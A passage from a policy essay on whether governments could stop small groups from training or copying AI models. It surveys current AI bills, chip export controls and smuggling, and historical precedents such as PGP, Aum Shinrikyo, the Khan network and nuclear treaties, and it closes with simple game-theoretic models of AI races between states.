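Both bills concern "frontier" or "advanced" models. If the regulator defines those words by a compute threshold anywhere near California's, neither bill would cover Marin, which is far below that level. A definition based on tested ability could cover a small developer later, as methods improve, but the regulator would then need some way to find models worth testing. Embedding evaluators with developers is practical only for a handful of companies with offices.

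Passing any of the three will take time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. An earlier bill, introduced in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would also require government testing before release for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. It has not become law.

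### China

China regulates small groups more tightly than either Europe or the United States does, and its rules have no compute threshold. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The measures do not cover organisations that develop AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so a private group could train a model of Marin's size but would need approval to open even a small chatbot to the public. A religious movement would also need a permit to publish religious material online.

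This approach avoids the problem of measuring compute. But it depends on a state that already decides who may publish what, and the Chinese rules exist partly to enforce political censorship. A democracy could adopt similar rules only by giving up protections that most of its citizens value more than control over chatbots.

In October 2026 China also proposed to control exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, so it would not cover GLM-5.3. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports, and its effect on future open models depends on how freely officials grant those licences. If officials refused licences for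 the strongest models, groups everywhere would lose their best source of free weights.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Would it cover a non-profit training at 2.5e24 FLOP? | What could it forbid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Lightly, if the model is open | Continued supply of a model in the EU |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | Nothing; it requires reports and safety plans |
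| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | No | Nothing; it requires reports and safety plans |
| California AB 2013 | In force | Yes | Nothing; it requires a summary of training data |
| China's interim measures | In force | Only if it serves the Chinese public | Public services without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | In committee, since revised | No | Work on a model, for a limited time in an emergency |
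| MONITOR Act | Announced 3 December | Probably not | Release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably not | Release of dangerous models; growth beyond set limits |

### Controlling the chips

A government that cannot detect a group's models might still find the group by tracking its hardware. Advanced chips depend on a small number of suppliers. Almost every AI chip needs TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and high-bandwidth memory, which is made by three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Barnett thinks tracking new chips as they leave a few factories would be considerably easier than tracing chips that companies have already sold. A completely new way of making chips could change that, but manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature.

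The United States has used this concentration against China, but has changed its policy many times. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Shortly before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration extended limits to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May, before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to fit the earlier rules, but it reversed that decision in July. In December it said Nvidia could also sell China the much stronger H200, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

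Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he still wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks cooperation with China on safety. Jensen Huang of Nvidia called the controls a failure in 2025 and argued that they had pushed Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Both men have a commercial interest in the question, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Nvidia wants to sell to them.

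Export controls sort buyers by country, which is their main limitation when applied to non-state groups. A church in Texas or a volunteer network in Germany can buy the same chips as any other customer in its country, and officials have no reason under the controls to ask what the chips are for.

Checks on cloud customers would address the problem more directly. In his 2023 order on AI, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers, as CSIS notes. The later SB 53 and RAISE laws cover only developers.

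The 2023 order also set a high threshold. It required reports on computing clusters capable of more than 1e20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Marin's 768 GB200s have about a fiftieth of that capacity.

Ansari describes a less demanding proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, in which providers would flag any customer whose chip-hours approached a legal threshold. Each provider sees only its own customers, so the scheme would require providers to share information. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software also recognised AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Those tests involved ordinary users, and nobody has systematically measured how the software performs against people trying to evade detection.

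Other proposals would have the chips report where they are. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require this for advanced chips that leave the United States, and Nvidia said that December that it had built optional software for the purpose. Such a system could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia was running in China. It would reveal very little about a chip that a group had bought legally and was using at home. (Whether rival states could use monitoring built into chips to check on each other is a separate engineering question.)

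### How many chips get through

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, gives the best-known estimate of smuggling. It estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range mainly reflects how little is known about the true number. If the middle estimate is right and each chip was about as fast as an H100, the chips smuggled that year could together have trained a model on the scale of Grok 4 in about 85 days. A training run of Marin's size would have needed only about 700 of them for the same time.

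The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months of 2025. Prosecutors have caught much less. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Operation Gatekeeper had uncovered a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At around $30,000 a chip, that is some 5,000 chips, or under 4 per cent of the middle estimate for 2024. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

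A smaller case is more relevant to non-state groups. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports to China that included 400 of Nvidia's older A100s, which together have about the computing power of 125 H100s. So investigators can sometimes catch a shipment the size of a small training cluster. They had a crime to investigate because the chips crossed a border, and keeping the same chips in a warehouse in Tampa would not have violated export law.

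Few people enforce export controls. Grunewald and Fist found that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department responsible for enforcing them, had a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The bureau's budget was about $191 million in 2025, roughly the price of 4,500 GB200 chips. The bureau also has to police sales of other goods, such as machine tools and aircraft parts.

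Even Nvidia, the world's largest chip designer, may not know where all its chips are. In December 2026 committees in both houses of Congress questioned Huang about Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China through Megaspeed, a customer. Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped to Megaspeed, as Hashim and colleagues report. If Congress and Nvidia can't agree on what happened to one large customer's chips, officials are unlikely to keep track of every hundred chips sold to small customers.

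These failures should not count too heavily against chip controls in general. Smugglers serve Chinese companies that pay well and are beyond the reach of American police. A non-state group inside a country that wanted to stop it would lack that money and be within reach of the police. That country's government could require dealers to register sales of data-centre chips, much as many countries do for firearms or explosives, and prosecute those who did not. No major government has tried this with AI chips, so the smuggling figures are weak evidence of how well it would work.

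### "Just distributed computing"

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, thinks attempts to govern AI as a whole rest on a mistake. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), Mueller argues that "AI" is a label for many different uses of machine learning, all of which run on the same worldwide system of computers, networks, data and software. Earlier uses such as search engines and social media raised many of the same worries. In Mueller's view, governing AI as a whole would require control of all four parts of the system, which would amount to controlling computing itself because almost everybody uses them for almost everything. Mueller would instead regulate particular applications, so that a medical AI falls under medical rules and a fraudulent one under fraud law.

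The usual reply is that, unlike ordinary computing, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of scarce chips in buildings that draw as much power as a town. The world's H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have filled at most about 1,570 clusters of 10,000, and the true number of such clusters was certainly smaller. A government can inspect a few hundred data centres without having authority over laptops. The reply seems right on this point, and Mueller's inference from "every part is everywhere" to "control must be total" fails because large clusters are not everywhere.

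The same calculation supports Mueller when the clusters are smaller. The world's stock of chips would fill up to 157,000 clusters of 100 chips, each large enough for the two-week run described at the start. Many would belong to hospitals, banks and film studios with no interest in language models. Power use is not much help in telling these apart from clusters that train language models. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that a large research collaboration trained in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to figures Ansari cites. That is a steady 150 kilowatts, about as much as 120 American homes use. Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on electricity use would flag innocent users.

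So the objection is weak against rules for frontier training, strong against rules for trailing models, and strongest against rules for altering a model that is already public. But Mueller's alternative, laws on applications, takes effect when somebody uses a model to do harm, which is adequate for fraud but may be too late for a biological weapon.

### What stricter control would cost

A government that decided to go after small clusters would have to watch many more people. Barnett, who favours keeping the option of a halt, says officials might lower the size at which clusters are monitored, ask internet providers to look for traffic that suggests training across many sites, or assign intelligence agencies to the search. They might also restrict some research and regularly interview researchers about their work, to slow the improvement of methods. Barnett expects a restraint lasting more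 than a few months to need some limits on research.

These measures would mostly affect innocent people. Internet providers would examine traffic from universities and businesses to look for one rogue project, and skilled opponents might still evade them. Interviewing researchers regularly would mean treating a whole profession as potential suspects. The public might accept such measures just after an AI catastrophe, but few democracies seem likely to adopt them beforehand, and the researchers most worth watching could move to a country that had not adopted them.

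Free-speech law is a further obstacle in the United States. During the encryption disputes of the 1990s, American courts treated source code as speech protected by the constitution. They have not settled whether the same goes for model weights. A file of a trillion numbers that no human can read looks less like speech than a program does, and a court might let the government restrict it because of what it does when somebody runs it. The paper that describes how to train the model would be harder to restrict, since American courts are very reluctant to let officials ban a publication in advance, and Marin's recipe consists largely of text and code.

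Governments have tended to avoid restricting published models. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule would have controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, but it exempted published weights. China's draft exempts what is already public, and the EU lightens the duties of open developers. All three choices protect useful research but leave a small group free to use what others have published.

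National borders limit what even a strict law could do. The AI Act applies to foreign developers that supply models in the EU. The Commission can fine those with offices or customers there, but it has little power over volunteers in a dozen countries who earn nothing in Europe. A court order against one volunteer might slow the others down, but they could continue unless their own governments also acted.

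Nobody knows how such a network would respond, because governments have barely tested their laws against a small group determined to build a model after being told to stop. The export prosecutions were against traders who moved chips for money. The pressure on model releases fell on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which complied. The independent groups known to have trained large models have mostly worked in the open, under laws that required almost nothing of them.

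## What earlier attempts to contain a technology show

Governments have tried to keep encryption software, nerve gas, germs and nuclear bombs out of private hands, and to limit one another's weapons. Some of the reasons these efforts worked or failed also apply to AI.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. The United States long classed strong encryption as a munition that nobody could export without a licence, because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away PGP, a program that let anyone with a home computer encrypt email in a way that, as far as outsiders could tell, no government could break. Copies soon reached other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the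 case in 1996 without charges. Convicting him might have deterred other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already abroad.

Companies were easier to control. American firms could generally export only software with short keys, typically of 40 bits, which allows

$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12}$$

possible keys. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such key in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long. Firms such as Netscape therefore sold a strong product at home and a weak one abroad, where some of their competitors had no such limits.

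Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the controls in court because he wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented. The State Department had told him he needed a licence for the computer code, for a set of instructions in plain English and even for the academic paper, though it later dropped the requirement for the paper. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, the controls covered source code on a floppy disk but not the same code in print. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy, applications that went to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the outcome. Two of the three judges held that this was an unconstitutional restraint on speech.

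According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew the ruling later in 1999 to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. In 2003 a lower court decided that Bernstein had no standing to sue over the remaining rules. Under the new rules of January 2000, companies could sell strong encryption to most foreign customers after a one-time review, and programmers could post open code online if they notified the government. Pressure from industry probably did more than the lawsuit to loosen the rules, since online shopping and banking needed strong encryption.

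The withdrawn opinion would give little protection to anyone who publishes model weights, because the judges relied on source code being "meant to be read and understood by humans". They also objected to the officials' almost unlimited discretion, so a licensing law with clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might have satisfied them.

The export rules did delay strong encryption in ordinary products for some years, but they weakened security for much longer. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export settings, and that attackers could exploit this against modern browsers. The rules never kept PGP from anybody determined to get it, and a government trying to withdraw a released AI model would have the same trouble. The harms are less similar. Encryption mainly protects its user, and societies have managed to live with criminals having it too, but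 that is little reassurance about a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, ran the largest weapons programme of any private group that investigators have uncovered. It grew out of a yoga school that Shoko Asahara opened in Tokyo in 1984, and by 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Asahara preached that the world was about to end. After winning only 1,783 votes in the 1990 general election, he decided to hasten the end himself.

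Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several scientists. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the movement was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its inner circle included a virologist, an organic chemist, a physician and an astrophysicist. *オウム真理教*, the Japanese edition of a study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), draws on interviews with former members, some of them on death row.

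Aum's biological programme failed completely. In 1990 members brewed an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, and sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even a member who slipped into a tank and nearly drowned. In 1993 the group sprayed anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings in a residential area, but the bacteria were a vaccine strain and harmed no one, as far as anybody knows. According to Bleek, Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

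Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Its chemists made sarin, a nerve agent, in a laboratory, and in June 1994 members released it in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges who were hearing a case against the movement. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway, which by Danzig and colleagues' count killed 13 people and sent about 6,000 to hospital. Aum had also built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but never got it working.

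Danzig and colleagues explain the difference partly by the kind of skill each field needs. A trained chemist can learn much from published papers, while growing dangerous bacteria takes hands-on practice. Chemists can also check the strength of a batch within an hour. Aum never found out whether its bacteria were effective, and its members variously blamed the bacteria, the sprayers and the wind for the failures.

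In this respect, training a language model is more like the chemistry. Much of the method is public, and the loss shows at every step whether the model is learning. Practical skill still matters, as the Consilience team found when its model did no better than guessing on an exam. But a group that downloads a finished model needs much less of it, because the developer has already done the training.

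Secrecy held Aum back as well. It could not advertise for a bacteriologist, so it gave the job to Seiichi Endo, who had studied viruses and owed his rank largely to his religious standing and his fund-raising. Masami Tsuchiya, the best chemist, complained to a superior about a production method he thought inferior. He got a severe scolding and had to use the method anyway, which he blamed on his low rank. Independent AI developers have avoided such problems because their work is legal. Marin hired staff openly and got help from researchers in two countries. A ban would make both much harder, so it might do some good even if the police rarely caught anyone.

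The Japanese police were slow to act. In November 1989 members of Aum murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for families of its recruits, along with his wife and baby son. An Aum badge lay in the flat, but the police did not visit Aum for 16 days, and by then Asahara had gone to Germany with several of the killers. When neighbours complained about the smell from the anthrax spraying, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. After the Matsumoto gas attack, the police suspected a man who lived beside the spot where the attackers had parked and whose wife was in a coma from the gas. Danzig and colleagues attribute the delays partly to Japan's fragmented police and the wide freedom of religious groups.

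Even so, fear of the police disrupted the programme badly. Aum dismantled its weapons facilities in 1990 when it expected a raid. It destroyed its purest sarin a few months before the subway attack for the same reason, and then attacked in a hurry with an impure batch. Danzig and colleagues think the purer sarin would have killed more people.

Police looking for a dangerous AI project would have fewer clues than Aum gave them. Aum's members had committed kidnappings and murders and filled a neighbourhood with a foul smell before they attacked the subway. Renting a hundred chips to train a model is legal in most countries, so police might have no crime to investigate until a group used its model to hurt somebody.

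### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear weapons technology to other countries. In the 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took designs and lists of suppliers home with him, which helped Pakistan build its bomb. From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a bomb design.

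American and British intelligence agencies watched A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network for years before they acted against it. In October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Pakistan's president pardoned him and did not let foreign investigators question him. Khan had run a government laboratory, and people still dispute how much the state knew about his smuggling, so his network was only partly a non-state group.

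The network's designs included computer files, and nobody can say how many copies survive. But the designs were not enough. Libya had ordered parts for about 10,000 centrifuges, yet it had no useful quantity of enriched uranium when it gave up its program, because it still lacked many of the parts and the engineers to make them work together. By contrast, someone who receives the weights of an AI model has a working product as soon as they load them onto a few chips.

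Soon after Khan's confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to make it a crime for non-state actors to develop, acquire, make, possess, transport or transfer weapons of mass destruction, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. States must also guard dangerous materials and control their export. The Council can impose duties on all UN members, so the resolution binds states that might never have signed a treaty. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan calls it the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind.

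Outsiders know much more about whether states have filed reports than about whether they enforce the rules. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025) reports that 185 states had submitted a first report by August 2025, while eight still had not, 21 years after Resolution 1540. Only 39 states had ever submitted a voluntary plan for carrying it out. Twenty-four states had asked for help, and the committee had vacancies among its experts. The committee keeps a table of each country's laws and measures, but the information comes mainly from the governments themselves, according to its *1540 Matrices*. In the Council's debate that month, delegates said that some states had trouble finding the technical expertise to comply, according to the United Nations.

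A similar resolution on AI could, on paper, cover even a single state that stayed outside an agreement and to which a banned group might move. All five permanent members of the Council, including the United States and China, would have to consent. Most countries might then pass laws fairly quickly, but the record of Resolution 1540 gives little reason to expect anyone to check how well those laws worked.

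### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that the treaty has no system for checking compliance, whereas the later Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit declared chemical plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

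The Soviet Union joined the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected Western scientists believed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

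Former Soviet officials have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. Neither side could reassure the other. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s working on inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would miss a determined cheat, since a weapons plant can look much like a vaccine plant, and that inspections might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. Both objections apply to AI, because developers train permitted and forbidden models on the same chips, and an inspector in a data centre could see secrets worth billions.

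The Soviet Union cheated on the ban on biological weapons, even though they should have been fairly easy to give up. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that they are unreliable, hard to control and often less useful to an army than conventional arms. A state that limited its own frontier AI would give up much more, both economically and militarily, so it would presumably be more tempted to cheat.

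### Inspections between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union eventually inspected each other's nuclear missiles, but it took them decades to agree to it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), Soviet leaders rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. For most of the next four decades, Soviet leaders treated inspections on their territory as spying. The two countries didn't sign a treaty that let each inspect the other's missile sites until 1987.

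START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, cut their long-range nuclear forces and provided for a dozen kinds of inspection. Its successor, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile at the base carried and picked one missile to check. The host opened it with a cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

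A few random checks go a long way. If a tenth of the entries on such lists were false, ten checks would catch at least one false entry with a probability of

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\ \text{per cent}.$$

Barnett cites START as a precedent for invasive monitoring between states that deeply distrust each other. It is a good precedent because each side let in officers of a country that had missiles aimed at it. But missiles are easier to monitor than AI development because they are large, number only in the hundreds and have no civilian use. A little cheating would also have mattered less under START, because fifty hidden warheads would have added about 3 per cent to either side's total, whereas one hidden training run might defeat the purpose of an AI agreement.

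The inspections also depended on relations between the two governments. These inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Nuclear bookkeeping

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons kept them and promised to work towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any, and could get help with nuclear power in return. Hatz describes an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. On this view, a similar AI agreement will have to wait until the major powers agree on what a stable balance in AI would look like.

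The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors work rather like auditors. For each site they calculate

$$\text{material unaccounted for} = \text{opening stock} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing stock}.$$

A gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material can mean theft or just imprecise measurement. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to extract about 8,000 kilograms a year from used fuel, so a 1 per cent error there would be 80 kilograms, or enough for ten bombs. For this reason inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. An auditor of AI chips would face the same problem. One per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 was about 157,000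 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model on the scale of Grok 4 in two and a half months.

The treaty's overall record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 2026 only nine do. South Africa built six bombs, then took them apart and let the IAEA verify this. The treaty isn't the only reason so few countries have the bomb. Bombs are also expensive, and the United States protected some allies that might have wanted their own and pressured others.

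The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in several ways. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Iraq cheated after joining. Iraqi engineers worked on enriching uranium at undeclared sites while inspectors regularly visited the declared ones and found nothing wrong. Outsiders discovered how far the work had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Since 1997 the IAEA has asked members to accept visits to undeclared sites as well.

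Samples that inspectors took in North Korea in 1992 suggested that the country had made more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea restricted their access, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Better detection would have made little difference, because no government was willing to risk a war to stop the weapons program.

### Where AI fits

The table places the training of frontier models and the copying of released models beside these cases.

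| | Scarce physical input | Visible facilities | Ease of copying | Civilian value | Capable actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enriched uranium or plutonium | Mostly | Low, since a design is useless without the material | Low for weapons, high for nuclear power | Nine states |
| Chemical weapons | Partly | Large plants only | Medium, since recipes spread but somebody must make each batch | Low for weapons, very high for chemistry | Many states, a few groups |
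| Biological weapons | No | No | Medium, since germs multiply but skill does not | Low for weapons, very high for biology | Many states, very few groups |
| Encryption software | No | No | Very high | Very high | Anyone with a computer |
| Training a frontier model | Yes, tens of thousands of chips | Yes | Low for chips, high for published methods | Very high | About a dozen companies |
| Copying a released model | A few chips to run it | No | Very high | Very high | Anyone who can rent the chips |

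Training a frontier model most resembles making nuclear weapons, because both need a scarce material and large sites. Copying a released model is much more like copying PGP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats American export controls on chips as the start of a non-proliferation regime and proposes a Secure Chips Agreement as AI's version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such an agreement could plausibly limit who trains frontier models, but it would do very little about models that are already public, which most non-state groups would use.

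Even for training, the nuclear comparison is weaker than the table suggests. Chips give off no radiation, so inspectors would find a hidden store harder to detect. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability also keeps falling, by a middle estimate of sixfold a year. For decades, the IAEA has counted 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for a bomb. If that amount fell at the same rate, it would be about 3 grams after five years, too little for inspectors to account for.

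States could also give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, because the two are at least partly separate. An AI model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, so states would find it harder to give up only the dangerous part.

A single failure to contain AI could also spread much further than a failure to contain nuclear weapons. North Korea's bomb added one nuclear state, but if one developer trained a dangerous model and published the weights, anybody could have it within days.

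Keeping the methods secret might help for a while. Before the first atomic bomb, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to stop publishing research on fission, but he had limited success at best, according to one study that Hatz reviews. Soviet spies later obtained secrets from the wartime bomb project despite its tight security. In another of the studies, Toby Ord concludes that important AI ideas would leak at a similar rate even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos. That seems plausible for ideas that fit on a few pages, but perhaps less so for the large private datasets and software that frontier companies also depend on.

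### How much a few cases can prove

START shows that bitter rivals can agree to inspections, and the Soviet programme shows that a state can cheat on a huge scale under a treaty without them. But single examples like these don't show how likely the same results would be with AI. Historians also can't rerun events to find out what caused them. The studies that Hatz reviews attribute the failure of the Baruch Plan to Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics, any one of which might have been enough on its own.

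Hatz reasonably argues that comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ a lot, for example as warnings or as a source of bold ideas, but the choice of comparison affects the answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concentrates on nuclear arms control partly because it offers the fullest record of hostile superpowers building agreements they could verify. That record is useful for finding methods that work, but it is a poor guide to how often such agreements succeed, because the history of biological weapons control is much less encouraging.

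Undiscovered cases are a more serious problem. Bleek counts two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them as an aerosol, Aum's and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. If investigators find half of all such attempts, there have been about four, but if they find one in ten, there have been about twenty. The known cases are also unlikely to be typical, because a group that attacks people is far more likely to be discovered than one that quietly gives up. Even large state programs can stay hidden. In 1988, outsiders still knew little about the Soviet program, the largest known breach of the Biological Weapons Convention.

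Fear can also lead people to overestimate the danger. After the subway attack, several prominent Americans predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No private group has since caused casualties on the scale they feared. This may be because the weapons are hard to make, because few groups want them or because the police have improved, and each explanation would imply something different for AI. The *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a guide to research on terrorism with these weapons, notes that people who doubt the danger and people who fear it both cite Aum as evidence.

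Even the best-studied case remains partly unclear. Danzig and colleagues repeatedly interviewed Aum's surviving chemist and doctor, but in their second edition they still had to correct their account of how the movement made its sarin. They advise governments to expect less from intelligence agencies, which have to judge such a group while it is still active and with much less information.

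## Formal models of why rivals struggle to agree

Two governments can both fear advanced AI and still race each other to build it. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a simple explanation. This explanation leaves out most of what happens between real governments, but its reasoning is easy to check.

### A game with two states

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. Each state's payoff covers security, wealth and whatever else it values. If both restrain their developers, each gets 3. If both let them race, they spend heavily, neither gains a lead, and each gets 1. If only one lets them race, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

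In a prisoner's dilemma, two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is one of several works that describe the AI race as a contest in which a state loses security if it slows down to improve safety and its rival does not. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. This formula has no term for a disaster that hurts both states, although preventing one is the main reason to want an agreement.

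To include the risk of a disaster, let L be the loss each state can expect from one whenever anyone races, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. (This L is unrelated to the loss that measures how well a model predicts text.) In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −L, 4 − L |
| A races | 4 − L, −L | 1 − L, 1 − L |

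If B restrains, A now gets 3 by restraining and 4 − L by racing, so restraint is better when L exceeds 1. Mutual restraint is then stable, meaning that neither state can do better by changing only its own choice. But mutual racing is also stable, however large L is, because if B races, A faces the same danger whatever it does and gets 1 more by racing too.

So when L exceeds 1, the result depends on what each state expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain with probability p, A does better by restraining when

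$$pL > 1.$$

A has to be more than 50 per cent sure that B will show restraint if L = 2, and more than 80 per cent sure if L = 1.25.

An agreement can add a penalty. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and a cheat they catch loses F, then cheating on a state that keeps its word pays 4 − L − qF. Keeping the agreement pays 3, so it is the better choice when

$$L + qF > 1.$$

If L is 0.4 and F is 2, the chance of detection has to exceed 30 per cent. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, makes the same argument without algebra. Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks that perfect verification is impossible, and that cheating only has to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, to deter it.

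No court can fine a great power, so the most likely penalty for cheating is that the other state resumes racing. A state caught cheating early then gets 1 − L instead of 4 − L, so F is 3. The agreement holds if q exceeds (1 − L)/3, so even with no shared danger, a chance of detection above one in three would be enough. But the other state has to discover the cheating before the cheater gains a lasting lead.

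The example assumes that there are only two states, that each acts as a single person would, and that they choose once, at the same time. It also assumes that they know each other's payoffs, that they agree about L, that L is the same whether one state races or both do, and that nobody else can build the technology. The published models change some of these assumptions, which changes several of the conclusions.

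### How much danger is enough

Two racing states are probably more dangerous than one. If the expected loss is L₁ with one racer and L₂ with two, A should join B's race only if L₂ − L₁ is less than 1. Mutual racing would therefore be unstable if the second racer added enough danger.

Low danger leads to racing and very high danger prevents it in a more detailed model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two companies choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, where full speed is 1. Whenever the leading company's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster becomes possible that would end both companies' profits. Each company's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If λ is roughly the danger per unit of time from racing, restraint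 can last when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta),$$

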